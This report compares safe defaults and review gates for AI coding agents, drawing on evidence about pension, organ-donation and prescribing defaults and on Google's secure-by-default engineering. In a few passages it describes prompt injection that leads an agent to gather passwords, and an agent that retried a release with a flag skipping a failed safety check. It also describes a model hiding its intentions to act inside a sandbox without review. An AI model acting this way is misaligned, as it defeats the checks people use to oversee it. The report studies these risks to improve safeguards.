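# Safe Defaults and Review Gates in the Deployment of AI Systems

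## Defaults, paved paths and review gates, and how to compare them

Safe defaults and review gates are two ways to control what an AI system does once people start using it. A default is the setting that applies when a person makes no choice, so a safe default protects people who never think about the setting. A review gate is a point where work stops until a person or group approves it. Both are older than modern AI. Web browsers warn users about known malicious sites by default, and banks have long required a second employee to approve large payments.

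AI companies now rely on both safe defaults and review gates because many of their systems are agents, which take actions such as running commands or sending messages to carry out a task. Programmers adopted agents early. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by the programming site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. An agent with a programmer's access can delete a database or publish a password during a routine job. To prevent this, a company can ship the agent with tight limits already on, or it can require someone to approve the risky steps. The question is which of the two stops a larger share of the actions it is meant to stop.

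### One change to a company's software

Suppose a customer of an invoicing software company complains that the program rounds tax wrongly, and a developer there hands the bug to an agent. The agent reads the code, edits it and runs the tests. Then it tries to download a code library that would make the fix simpler. Once the fix works, the company has to release the new version to its customers.

A default takes effect before the developer types anything. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts with network access off and can write only to its workspace, usually the folder the developer opened, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A sandbox enforces these limits. OpenAI describes it as a constrained environment in which the operating system launches each command with reduced permissions, which any process started by the command inherits. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026)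 covers how this works on macOS, Linux and Windows. The agent can still read almost any file on the computer, so much of the protection comes from the network block. If an attacker hides instructions in a file the agent reads, a trick known as prompt injection, the agent may obey and collect the company's passwords. But its commands have no connection over which to send them, even if the developer doesn't notice the attack.

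Gates act later, and this story has two. The download needs the network, so Codex stops and shows a permission prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action before it runs. The developer reads the command and answers. The other gate is the release, where a colleague must read the change and approve it before customers get it. Google applies a similar rule to sensitive parts of its own systems. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (Kern, 2024) reports that a program there typically gets sensitive privileges only if a trusted build system produced it from code that takes two people to change. The developer answering the prompt wants the bug fixed and so has a strong reason to click yes, while the colleague reviewing the release has less at stake in finishing today.

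Permission prompts also lead to what Anthropic and others call approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after answering many similar requests. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that users of Cursor, another coding agent, stop reading carefully after enough prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, and found that scrutiny also depends on time pressure, trust in the agent and the importance of the task. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference, since people may approve only because they are tired.

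### From optional setting to mandate

Defaults and gates belong to a wider range of measures, from protections the user has to ask for to protections nobody can refuse.

| Measure | Who decides | When | What it costs to refuse the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional setting | The user | Whenever the user thinks of it | Nothing; doing nothing is refusal |
| Default | The vendor or an administrator, unless the user changes it | Before work starts | One deliberate act, such as a flag or a line in a settings file |
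| Paved path | A central team builds it; each project team chooses whether to use it | When a project starts, and at each departure | The extra work of building and maintaining an alternative |
| Review gate | The approver | At the step itself, every time | The work waits, or someone has to evade the rule |
| Mandate | The vendor, the employer or the law | In advance, for everyone it covers | Loss of access |

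The same safeguard can move from option to default to requirement. Google offered a second login step to all account holders as an option in 2011 and began enrolling eligible accounts automatically in 2021. It then scheduled a mandate for Google Cloud customers, starting in 2025 with those who log in with a password. The protection against a stolen password was much the same at each stage, but who had to act changed. Google describes automatic enrollment as "secure by default", meaning that the product's out-of-the-box settings are secure and users need do little to protect themselves.

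A paved path is a supported set of tools that has safety built in and is easier to use than the alternatives. The software company Red Hat describes it as a supported road to production for teams that do not want to learn every detail of the underlying technology. Netflix calls it the "Paved Road". Spotify's *How We Use Golden Paths to Solve Fragmentation in Our Software Ecosystem* calls it the "Golden Path" and describes steering everybody towards it.

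Google's internal database tools are a paved path that prevents a common attack, in which someone types a database command into a web form and a poorly written program runs it. The tools reject ordinary text as a query and accept only a special type, which programmers assemble with a builder that cannot add arbitrary text from outside. Programmers who use these tools are protected even if they don't know the attack exists. Kern argues for this approach because good written guidance has existed for decades, yet the same flaws persist, since nobody can follow hundreds of subtle rules correctly every time. Expert review does not solve this problem, because experts who must read hundreds of thousands of lines of code will miss things, and their verdict covers only the version they read.

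A mandate is a requirement with no opt-out. Google, for instance, requires its entire workforce to log in with a physical security key. A mandate still depends on somebody's decision, but an administrator makes it once for the whole organisation, so workers can't skip the requirement when they are in a hurry.

Most real systems combine several of these measures. OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff use Codex. The sandbox is a mandate, since managed settings permit only the read-only and workspace modes and employees cannot override them. Inside the sandbox, the agent works without asking. It can reach some internet addresses, is blocked from others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. These network rules are a default with an exception process, which is a way to get permission to leave the default. Google does the same for code by requiring an expert's review before its programmers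 change certain critical safe settings in its frameworks. For emergencies, it has a "break-glass" route that lets an engineer act directly on live systems but leaves an audit trail.

A gate can also be the default. For a long time Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users for permission before most actions unless they chose otherwise. In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace these prompts with auto mode, in which a model checks each risky action. Interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, except for organisations whose accounts Anthropic has set up for US health-privacy rules. This report treats auto mode as a default from here on, because it applies without anyone choosing it and work does not wait for a person. Even so, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

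### What counts as compliance

People use "compliance" for at least three different things, and a safeguard can achieve one of them without the others.

Sometimes the word means that the setting is switched on. This is easy to count but can mislead. If a developer writes "auto" as the starting mode in a project's own Claude Code settings file, the line has no effect, though it does work in the settings file in the user's home folder. OpenAI warns that the Codex sandbox may fail inside a container such as Docker if the container's configuration blocks operations the sandbox needs. An auditor who checked only the settings would count both as switched on.

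Elsewhere it means that people followed the procedure: someone asked, someone approved, and the log recorded it. Following the procedure doesn't guarantee careful review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Close reading may not help either, because a prompt shows a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents damaging users' files, gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

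Safeguards are meant to prevent harm, but prevented harm is the hardest outcome to observe. A company with a year free of incidents may have excellent safeguards, or it may have had no dangerous actions to stop.

For comparing safeguards, a useful definition of compliance is that the safeguard is in place and working on the actions it is meant to cover. This requires more than a signature but does not guarantee a good outcome. Researchers can test compliance directly by planting dangerous actions and counting how many the safeguard stops. A safeguard's catch rate is the share of dangerous actions reaching it that it stops.

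### A simple measure

To compare a default with a gate, ask of each what share of all dangerous actions it stops.

A default can only stop actions in sessions where it is still on. Let *s* be the share of dangerous actions that fall under opt-outs, and *d* the catch rate of the default on the rest. A gate can only stop actions that someone puts in front of the reviewer. Let *r* be the share of dangerous actions that reach the reviewer, and *v* the reviewer's catch rate. Then:

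- the default stops (1 − *s*) × *d* of the danger;
- the gate stops *r* × *v* of it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a default catches 90% of the dangerous actions it sees, and that a quarter of the danger comes from people who have opted out. The default then stops 0.75 × 0.9, or 67.5%, of the danger. If every dangerous action reaches a reviewer, who catches 15%, the review gate stops 15%. The two are equal when (1 − *s*) × 0.9 = 0.15, where *s* is the share of danger from people who have opted out, so the default stops more until *s* reaches about 83%.

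With different inputs, a careful gate can do better than the default. A reviewer who sees every dangerous action and catches 80% of them stops more than the same default does, but if only half of those actions reach the reviewer, the gate catches 40% and again does worse. The figures are invented but plausible. In Anthropic's test, people caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting in bypass mode, which has neither prompts nor automated checks.

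That last figure measures sessions, while *s* measures danger and is often larger. If ten out of a hundred developers opt out, and each runs into three times as many dangerous actions as a colleague who kept the default, those ten account for 30 of 120 units of danger, or 25%.

There is good reason to expect this skew, because risky work drives people to opt out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that any task needing access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the sandbox's isolation, and those tasks can affect the most. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pressure inside OpenAI. Codex's limits frustrate users and often rule out long background jobs, so some users switch to Full Access, where the sandbox blocks nothing. Others keep the default but write a rule allowing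 any command that begins with "python", which permits nearly anything. These partial opt-outs are easy to miss because the setting still looks safe. The file-damage study found auto-approval in 80 of its 290 reports, but one cannot say whether 80 is high without knowing how much work people did in that mode. Similarly, some of the script-injection flaws that remain in Google's web applications come from old components that Google exempted from its safe framework.

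The skew can also go in the opposite direction. OpenAI suggests that developers who want a container as their security boundary turn off the Codex sandbox inside it. A developer who does this carefully counts as having opted out but adds little danger. So *s* has to be measured by where the dangerous actions are, not by counting flags in settings files.

For a review gate, *v* falls as the number of requests grows. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the dangerous requests among the first ten of the day and 10% of those after that. If the dangerous requests are spread evenly through the day, the reviewer catches 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15% of them when a hundred requests arrive, and 35% when twenty arrive.

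Approval requests can easily number more than a hundred. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues show that 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 crossed its boundary. Under manual approval, each of the 720 would have interrupted somebody. An automated reviewer handled them instead and refused seven. A person applying the same standard would approve about a hundred requests for every one they refused, which is poor training for spotting the ones to refuse.

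Users respond by cutting the number of prompts, which lowers *r*. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang et al., 2026) found that the "always allow" option reduces fatigue but silently widens what the agent may do without asking. Letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox keeps the limits in place if the sandbox is configured correctly. Anthropic ran into the problem of overly broad permissions when it built auto mode. Many users had written blanket approval rules for convenience, and these would have let the commands most able to do damage bypass its automated check. Auto mode therefore suspends such rules while it runs.

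These two effects are the best argument for combining the measures. In the worked example, people could opt out of the default freely. If each exception goes to the tired reviewer instead, who catches 15% of the dangerous ones, the total rises only from 67.5% to about 71%. But a good default also leaves the reviewer with fewer requests to check. If it cuts them to ten a day, the same reviewer catches 60% of the dangerous exceptions, and the total reaches 82.5%.

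### What the measure leaves out

The measure doesn't count delay or false blocks, the harmless actions that a safeguard stops. A safeguard that blocked every action would have a perfect catch rate but be useless. Delay and false blocks can both be large because dangerous actions are rare. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, a check that wrongly stops 2% of the harmless ones will stop about 200 of them to catch at most 10 dangerous ones. False blocks also affect *s*, because irritated users turn the safeguard off. When Anthropic built auto mode, its quick filter blocked too much, so Anthropic added a slower model to re-examine whatever the filter flagged, and accepted that a few more dangerous actions would get through. Gates also cause delay when nobody is available to approve an action. If an agent working overnight reaches a permission prompt at 11 p.m., it does nothing until morning.

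The measure also leaves out deterrence, because it counts only attempted dangerous actions. A developer who knows that a colleague will read the change may drop a risky shortcut before anyone sees it. People can also learn to get around a gate, for instance by splitting a large change into small ones that attract less attention. Agents do something similar. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a release command failed a safety check and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Refusals can also help agents find an acceptable way to do a task. At OpenAI, Codex receives the reasons for a refusal and goes on to find such a way in more than half of cases.

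A catch rate counts every dangerous action equally, so it can hide a rare disaster. Suppose that of a hundred dangerous actions, ninety-nine would each do one unit of damage, and one, the deletion of the customer database, would do a thousand. A default that stops the ninety-nine but misses the deletion has a catch rate of 99% and prevents 9% of the harm, while a gate on database deletions alone has a catch rate of 1% and prevents 91%. Weighting each action by its likely damage would fix this in principle, but the largest harms have the fewest past cases from which to estimate a weight. This is a strong reason to keep a human gate on a few irreversible steps, even where a default does better on the average action.

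Finally, people can only set defaults against hazards they have thought of. OpenAI's automated reviewer, Auto-review, checks only actions that cross the sandbox's edge, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox without being reviewed. A colleague who reads a release attentively might notice something odd without having a rule for it. Once somebody has recognised a new hazard, defaults have an advantage because their maintainers can change the setting for everyone at once. Google's security teams routinely add protections to existing applications this way, often with no work from the teams that run them.

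## Trials and natural experiments on defaults outside software

A default protects only the people who stay with it. Economists, psychologists and doctors have spent decades measuring how many people keep the defaults in pension plans, donor registers and prescription forms. Most of their studies compare opt-in, where something happens only if the person asks for it, with opt-out, where it happens unless the person objects.

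*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 data sets comparing opt-in and opt-out choices, covering 73,675 people. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (*d* = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). An effect of that size means that if a third of people would ask for an option, about two thirds keep it when it is the default. In the 38 data sets with a yes-or-no outcome, the default raised uptake by 27 percentage points on average.

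### Why people stay, and when they don't

Psychologists usually give three reasons for the effect. People take a default as advice because they assume whoever chose it thought it was a good idea. They also feel as if they already own it, so they judge the alternatives by what they would lose in switching. Finally, keeping the default takes no effort.

To test these explanations, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters score how strongly each study's design would trigger each one. Designs that looked more like advice had larger effects, as did those that felt more like the status quo, though the status quo result weakened under a stricter statistical method. Effort made no measurable difference, but this finding deserves little weight because the pooled studies hardly varied the effort of opting out. Real policies do vary it, as in Chile, which once let people refuse organ donation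 by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card and later required a notarised statement.

The effects varied very widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and worse for environmental choices, but these patterns and the three causes left most of the variation unexplained. In one study with a negative result, 52% of parents accepted the human papillomavirus vaccine for their sons when vaccination was the default, compared with 75% when they had to ask for it.

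Time pressure may explain some of the spread in default effects. In *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021), volunteers earned a small bonus and then chose whether to keep it or give it to charity, with one of the two options set as the default. The researchers timed each choice in the first experiment, where the bonus was ten cents, and imposed time limits as short as two seconds in later ones. The default influenced people who decided quickly but had little or no effect when they had longer. This held even when participants did not know that their time was limited. Two earlier studies had found no effect of time, but their quickest participants took about 20 seconds in one and more than four minutes in the other.

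Making a small donation in an online experiment is very different from choosing a pension, and time pressure can't fully explain the effect of defaults. New employees have weeks to think about a retirement plan, yet the default still has a large effect on who joins. Defaults are one kind of nudge, which in this literature means any change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. A 2026 review, *Emotion Beyond Bias*, reports that people's response to nudges depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately.

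### How much survives publication bias

Studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that find nothing, so an average of published results tends to be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this bias by testing whether small, imprecise studies scatter evenly around the average and filling in the ones that seemed to be missing. This added eight studies and raised the estimate to 0.80, whereas correcting for the usual bias would have lowered it. They warn that a related test they ran is unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

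Research on nudges in general gives more reason to worry. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average effect size of 0.43. Two critical replies appeared in the same journal within months. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) combined several statistical corrections and reduced the average to between 0.04 and 0.11. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) accepted that nudges may work under certain conditions but argued that researchers have barely identified those conditions.

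A more recent reanalysis, Cai, Pernoud and Xu's *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026), gives a slightly higher figure. It models both selective publication and the practice of adjusting an analysis until the result is significant. It estimates that null and negative results are published at about 8% of the rate of significant positive ones. Its corrected average is 0.17, compared with 0.53 in the published results it used, and the margin of error includes zero.

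All these averages lump defaults together with reminders, labels and smaller plates. The nearest thing to a figure for defaults is Maier and colleagues' estimate for "structure" nudges, the group that includes them. It falls from 0.58 to 0.12 when they use every result, and to 0.23 when they keep only the most precise result from each study. The range of plausible values runs from zero to almost 0.5, and they call the evidence undecided. The difference matters a great deal in practice:

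| Share choosing the option without the default | With the default, if d = 0.68 | With the default, if d = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 18% |
| 50% | 81% | 61% |
| 80% | 98% | 88% |

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticises these corrections for assuming that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the published estimates are positive, so a curve centred near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished. The data are also consistent with most nudges doing almost nothing, a few doing a lot, and hardly any backfiring. Even in the critics' models, the positive effects average between 0.26 and 0.44.

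That last figure is less reassuring than it sounds for someone choosing a nudge, because nobody knows beforehand whether a particular nudge will be one of the positive ones. The direction of a default's effect is easier to predict. Only two of the 58 results were significantly negative, so it is safe to conclude that a default usually moves people towards the chosen option. The 27-point average is best treated as an upper estimate for a new setting, and estimating the size of the effect there requires trials in similar conditions.

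### Retirement saving

A 401(k) is an American workplace retirement account to which the employer often adds money in proportion to the employee's contributions. Many companies used to enroll only employees who signed up. Madrian and Shea (2001) found that 86% of new employees participated when the company enrolled them automatically, against about 50% when they had to ask. Some companies also use automatic escalation, which raises the employee's contribution each year, usually by 1% of pay, unless the employee objects.

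Joining a retirement plan does not necessarily leave people with more money at retirement, so Choi, Laibson and colleagues measured savings in *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024). They studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. The new rules covered only people hired after a certain date, which created a natural experiment comparing 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. The researchers converted each person's savings into the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same balance on leaving the firm.

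Using data on what employees did, Choi and colleagues estimated that automatic enrolment and escalation raise long-run saving by 0.6% of income. Projecting first-year contributions forward gives 2.6%, but this assumes that 85% of employees accept escalation, that everyone keeps the employer's contributions and that nobody withdraws savings early. Adding escalation at firms that already had automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.2% of income.

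The gain was smaller than expected partly because employees who had to sign up for themselves did so over the following years and raised their contributions faster than those enrolled automatically. People were also less passive than the theory suggests. At the firms with automatic enrolment alone, about half of the employees still there after five years had changed their contribution at least twice since their fourth month. At the firm with the highest default contribution among those four, 5% of pay, the gap in contributions between the two groups had nearly closed within a year, although more people were still taking part under automatic enrolment. Choi and colleagues think the default led some employees to save less than they otherwise would have.

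Many employees opt out of automatic contribution increases. In a larger sample of 21 firms, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. The earlier estimate of 85% came mostly from data that ended before the first increase was due, so it missed anyone who opted out at the last moment. Acceptance was higher among plans run by the investment company Vanguard, at 63%, 63% and 60%. But when Choi and colleagues used the Vanguard rates in their calculation, the gain rose by only 0.4% of income at the firms with escalation. Most of the employees who accepted an increase would have raised their contributions at a similar pace anyway.

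Job changes further reduce the savings gained from automatic enrolment. Across the firms, between 43% and 90% of new employees left within five years. A person who moves to another firm with escalation starts again at the lowest contribution rate. Those who leave early often forfeit the employer's contributions as well, because many firms let staff keep them only after several years of service. At one firm, about a fifth of new employees left before they could be automatically enrolled.

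Withdrawals removed more than half of the remaining gain at the firms that introduced automatic enrolment, with or without escalation, and 30% of it at the firms that only added escalation. On average, people leaving a firm cashed out 42% of their balance. Employers could close accounts holding less than $1,000 and post a cheque without asking. Automatic enrolment creates many such accounts, so the share withdrawn was about 9 percentage points higher among the employees it covered.

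Nine firms make a small sample, and a broader one could give a different total, but the leaks also appear in much larger data sets. Alight, which supplied the records, reports that 40% of departing workers across more than two million participants cash out everything. The initial default sharply raised enrolment, as its designers intended. But savings build up only if people keep saving through every later decision, and each one gave them a new chance to stop. Choi and colleagues suggest that governments wanting larger gains may need to make early withdrawal harder or make some saving compulsory.

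### Organ donation

Organ donation is the best-known example of a default, though consent rates can differ widely from actual donation rates. In 2003, Johnson and Goldstein compared consent in 11 European countries. An average of 98% of people counted as donors in the seven countries that presumed consent unless a person objected, compared with about 15% in the four that required people to register.

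Organ donation requires more than recorded consent. The person has to die in circumstances that leave the organs usable, a hospital needs staff who can recover them, and in many countries the family must agree. An early default may have little effect on later steps. In a British experiment with 4,005 adults, participants who had to untick a box to avoid visiting the donor register's website were much more likely to say they would visit it than those who had to tick a box to do so, but fewer than 1% of all participants completed the registration.

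An earlier review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2019), reached a more hopeful conclusion about the final outcome. Of the studies that compared the two systems, it listed 21 in favour of presumed consent on consent, donation or transplants. One found a decrease, and four results showed no clear difference. Several comparisons between countries found that donation from the dead was 13% to 43% higher under presumed consent, after adjusting for factors such as health spending and road deaths. But countries that presume consent differ from others in ways that are hard to adjust for, such as religion or the number of transplant surgeons. Steffel and colleagues noted that several of the favourable studies made no such adjustments, and they treated presumed consent as one factor among many.

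Following the same country before and after a change avoids much of this problem. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) did this for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, with data up to 2022. Donation was already rising by about 2.7% a year, and the switch to opt-out produced no jump above that trend and no faster growth afterwards. The central estimate was a 1.7% fall in the odds of donation, with an interval from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. The weakness is that the study covers only five countries. The other 34 with presumed consent were excluded, mostly because they had changed their laws before reliable records began.

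A larger study, *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025), found a drawback that earlier research had mostly ignored. In countries that switched to opt-out organ donation between 2000 and 2023, the number of living donors, who mostly give a kidney or part of a liver, fell by 29%. The number of deceased donors rose by 7%, which could easily be chance. In follow-up experiments, people under an opt-out system were more likely to believe that deceased donors already supplied enough organs. The University of Hamburg's *Opt-out system does not automatically mean more available organs* (2025) adds that the reluctance to donate while alive did not extend to donations to close family.

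The favourable and unfavourable studies conflict less than they appear to. Presumed consent may add a few per cent to donations from the dead. The two newer studies don't rule that out, but they do rule out an effect anywhere near as large as the gap between 15% and 98% on the registers. Signing up shows that someone chose to donate, but being registered under presumed consent may show only that they never got round to objecting. Steffel and colleagues suggest that this makes relatives more hesitant to agree. In Chile, families refused more often after the law changed.

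Safety settings carry a similar risk, because people who believe a default has dealt with a hazard may take less care themselves. But Choi and colleagues cite a 2024 laboratory experiment by Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch in which good defaults freed people's attention for other tasks. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people understand what the default covers.

### Doctors and the prescription form

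Electronic prescribing is the closest match to a developer at work, because a doctor may face the same default several times a day, under time pressure, with the training to judge whether it fits. Savers and organ donors face a default only once or a few times in their lives.

The best evidence is a randomised trial at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx, which Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) report in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*. The hospital group wanted to send patients home with fewer opioid painkillers for short-term pain, such as pain from an injury, because leftover tablets lead to misuse. Most of its order forms had a default of 30 tablets or left the number blank. The researchers randomly assigned 36 clinics and emergency departments to keep the old form or use one with a default of 10, which prescribers could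 change to any number. The trial covered 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients, from six months before the change to 18 months after it.

At the sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38% to 54%. At the other sites it also rose, from 28% to 36%, because doctors everywhere were becoming more careful with opioids. After adjustment for this trend and for differences between the sites, the default added 7.6 percentage points. The average prescription shrank by about two tablets. A simple before-and-after study would have roughly doubled the estimated effect on the share of small prescriptions. Several studies on this question have that design, including *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed*, in which a single hospital lowered its default to 12 tablets and told its clinicians about the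 change. Prescribing fell, but the study cannot separate the effects of the default, the announcement and the pandemic.

A gain of 7.6 points is far below the 27-point average from the pooled studies. Nearly half the prescriptions at the sites with the new default were still for more than 10 tablets. Doctors who thought a patient needed more changed the number.

Between six and 18 months after the change, the share of small prescriptions at those sites rose by another two percentage points relative to the other sites. If daily exposure were teaching doctors to ignore the default, the effect should have shrunk.

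The outcomes for patients were less clear. Over the following 30 days, patients at the sites with the new default received fewer tablets in total and made no more hospital visits. Their total opioid dose was also lower, but not by enough to rule out chance. An exploratory analysis found more repeat prescriptions and emergency visits for the more tightly controlled drugs than for the weaker ones. Some patients may have gone home with too little medication, which would be comparable to a false block by a review gate.

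Removing a bad default can help too. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, report that opioid prescribing fell at an emergency department after it deleted its preset quantity and clinicians had to enter a number. The study is a four-month before-and-after comparison at one hospital, and Bachhuber and colleagues describe the results of two earlier attempts as mixed.

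### When a default lasts

Opting out lasts longer under the pension default than under the prescribing default, a difference the pooled averages miss. A doctor who types 30 tablets changes one prescription, and the next form starts at 10 again, whereas an employee who declines escalation stays out until they choose to rejoin. Departures from the pension default therefore accumulate, and acceptance fell at each date, while the prescribing default held for 18 months. Doctors and savers differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish that the length of an opt-out explains the results, but they are consistent with people reacting to each decision as it came.

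Developers can usually opt out either for one command or for much longer. Approving a single command that needs the network leaves the default in place for the next one, but editing a settings file removes it for months, and the developer has no reason to think about it again.

Keeping the safe default can take extra effort for a developer, but not for a doctor. Accepting 10 tablets is quicker than typing another number, so the safe choice is also the easiest. The same is true of an agent's sandbox as long as the work stays inside it, as it did for 93% of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot. The remaining actions interrupt the developer, and the easiest choice is then to switch the sandbox off. Time pressure kept White and colleagues' volunteers to the default, but in this case it would probably push people away from it.

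Choi and colleagues describe an economic model by Choukhmane in which a one-off switching cost of about $250 helps to explain why savers keep the default. As a rough comparison, $250 is two and a half hours of work for a developer whose time is worth $100 an hour. If a safe setting took five minutes a day and switching it off took two and a half hours, the developer would recover that time in 30 working days. Switching it off often takes only a change to one line in a file, and the developer would recover that time on the first morning.

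Two of the other causes carry over better. Someone new to a tool has no earlier setting to miss and may well take the default as the maker's advice. A developer who has already worked without limits is less likely to do so when an update adds them, because the limits then feel like a loss. Preference also matters. Most developers presumably want to avoid deleting a database, just as most employees want to save, but in the moment they want to finish the task more.

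Like someone who changes jobs, a developer who sets up a new computer or starts a project in a fresh container may begin again from whatever configuration is there. If the maker's default is safe, the move restores the protection that an old opt-out had removed, unless the developer copies the old settings file across.

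## Field data from software that was made secure by default

Software companies also have to deal with old opt-outs, on a larger scale. A company that adopts a safer way of writing code or logging in still has the code and accounts that people created before. Google, GitHub and Microsoft have published figures on how they handled this. Their data cover real products and millions of people, far more than the trials of defaults did, but each company measured its own work, mostly without a proper comparison group.

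### How Google nearly eliminated cross-site scripting

Cross-site scripting is a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. For example, a shop's search page might display the visitor's search term, which it takes from the page's address. An attacker can write an address whose search term is a small program and post the link elsewhere. If the site puts the term into the page unchecked, the browser of anyone who clicks the link will run the program as if the shop had written it. The attacker can then read private data, such as the cookies that keep the visitor logged in.

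Programmers can prevent this by cleaning every piece of outside text before it reaches the page. A large site may have hundreds of places where outside text enters a page, and missing one is enough to allow an attack. Google's alternative, called Safe Coding, moves the job from individual programmers to shared tools. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, by Wang, Bangert and Kern, describes how the company introduced it.

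Google first built a safe interface. Its security engineers read the technical standards for web pages and listed every browser function that can cause text to run as code. They wrote a replacement for each one that rejects ordinary text and accepts only special types of value, as Google's database tools do. A programmer can get such a value by writing it into the program, by passing outside text through a cleaning tool, or by using a template that cleans whatever goes into it. A fourth method accepts any text but requires a security expert's review.

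Some Google projects had already adopted the safe interface by choice. From early 2018, the company's compilers, the programs that check and translate code before anyone can use it, rejected the old functions in all new JavaScript. Code that fails to compile can't enter Google's shared repository. Where possible, the error message suggests a fix.

Google set up an exception process for the rare task that the safe interface can't handle. The programmer sends the code to a security expert, who first checks whether a safe function would work instead. If not, the expert checks that the code is structured so that they can judge its safety confidently, and may ask for changes before approving it. Between October 2018 and February 2019, the experts received fewer than eight requests a week on average. Google's programmers were submitting about 10,000 JavaScript changes a week, so fewer than one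 change in a thousand needed an exception.

The last step was to convert old code. Google had automatically exempted every existing file that broke the new rule, because otherwise thousands of people would have had to stop and rewrite their work. Some teams then converted their files using tools that apply the same fix in many places, and a company-wide campaign in October 2018 sped this up. Where a product was changing quickly, Google sometimes waited for the old code to disappear. By the end of 2020, less than 1% of more than a million files were exempt, even though Google had kept adding functions to the banned list.

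The results are counts of flaws that outside researchers reported. In one product, a team with a few tens of engineers spent about a year on the conversion. Researchers reported ten flaws of this kind in the year before, two during the conversion and one in the year after. If the rate had not changed, a split of ten to one or better would occur only about 0.6% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the team was an early adopter, and a year of rewriting would have removed old flaws regardless of the rule for new code.

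The company-wide figures are a better test of the ban itself. The amount of exempted code was shrinking, so if the ban had done nothing, that code's share of the flaws should have fallen. Instead it rose significantly, which suggests that new code was producing fewer flaws. This is also a real case in which opt-outs carried a disproportionate share of the risk.

*Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) reports that a decade earlier, a single large application such as Gmail had tens of these flaws a year. Kern (2025), in *Safe Coding*, reports that hundreds of applications built on the safe frameworks now average less than one report a year together. Google's database tools have had no reported injection flaws for more than a decade. These figures count only reported flaws, so others may remain undiscovered. But Google pays for reports and has given outside experts millions of dollars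 for this kind of flaw, so people have good reason to look.

Google needs few people to maintain its secure defaults, relative to its size. Its paper *High-Confidence, Scalable Secure Development* reports that about a dozen full-time security engineers support more than ten thousand developers. Other companies may find this harder. Wang and colleagues list conditions that kept the staffing low, including a single repository that the experts can read, one set of build tools for everybody and compulsory code review.

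Safe Coding also depends on programmers meaning well. Kern notes that a programmer could get outside text past the compiler by rebuilding it one character at a time from approved pieces, but considers this so obviously wrong that trusted colleagues are very unlikely to do it. Coding agents may not deserve the same trust, given that the agent in Anthropic's log responded to a failed safety check by retrying with an option to skip it.

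### Rust in Android

A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write memory that it shouldn't, such as memory past the end of a list or memory it has already freed. Attackers can often use such a flaw to take control of the program. Most older operating-system code is written in C or C++, where programmers must avoid these flaws themselves. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects code that could cause them, except in blocks that the programmer has marked as "unsafe".

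Around 2019, Google began to move new work on Android, its phone operating system, to Rust and other memory-safe languages. Google reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts the share for 2025 below 20%. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the drop in share was not only due to other kinds of flaw becoming more common.

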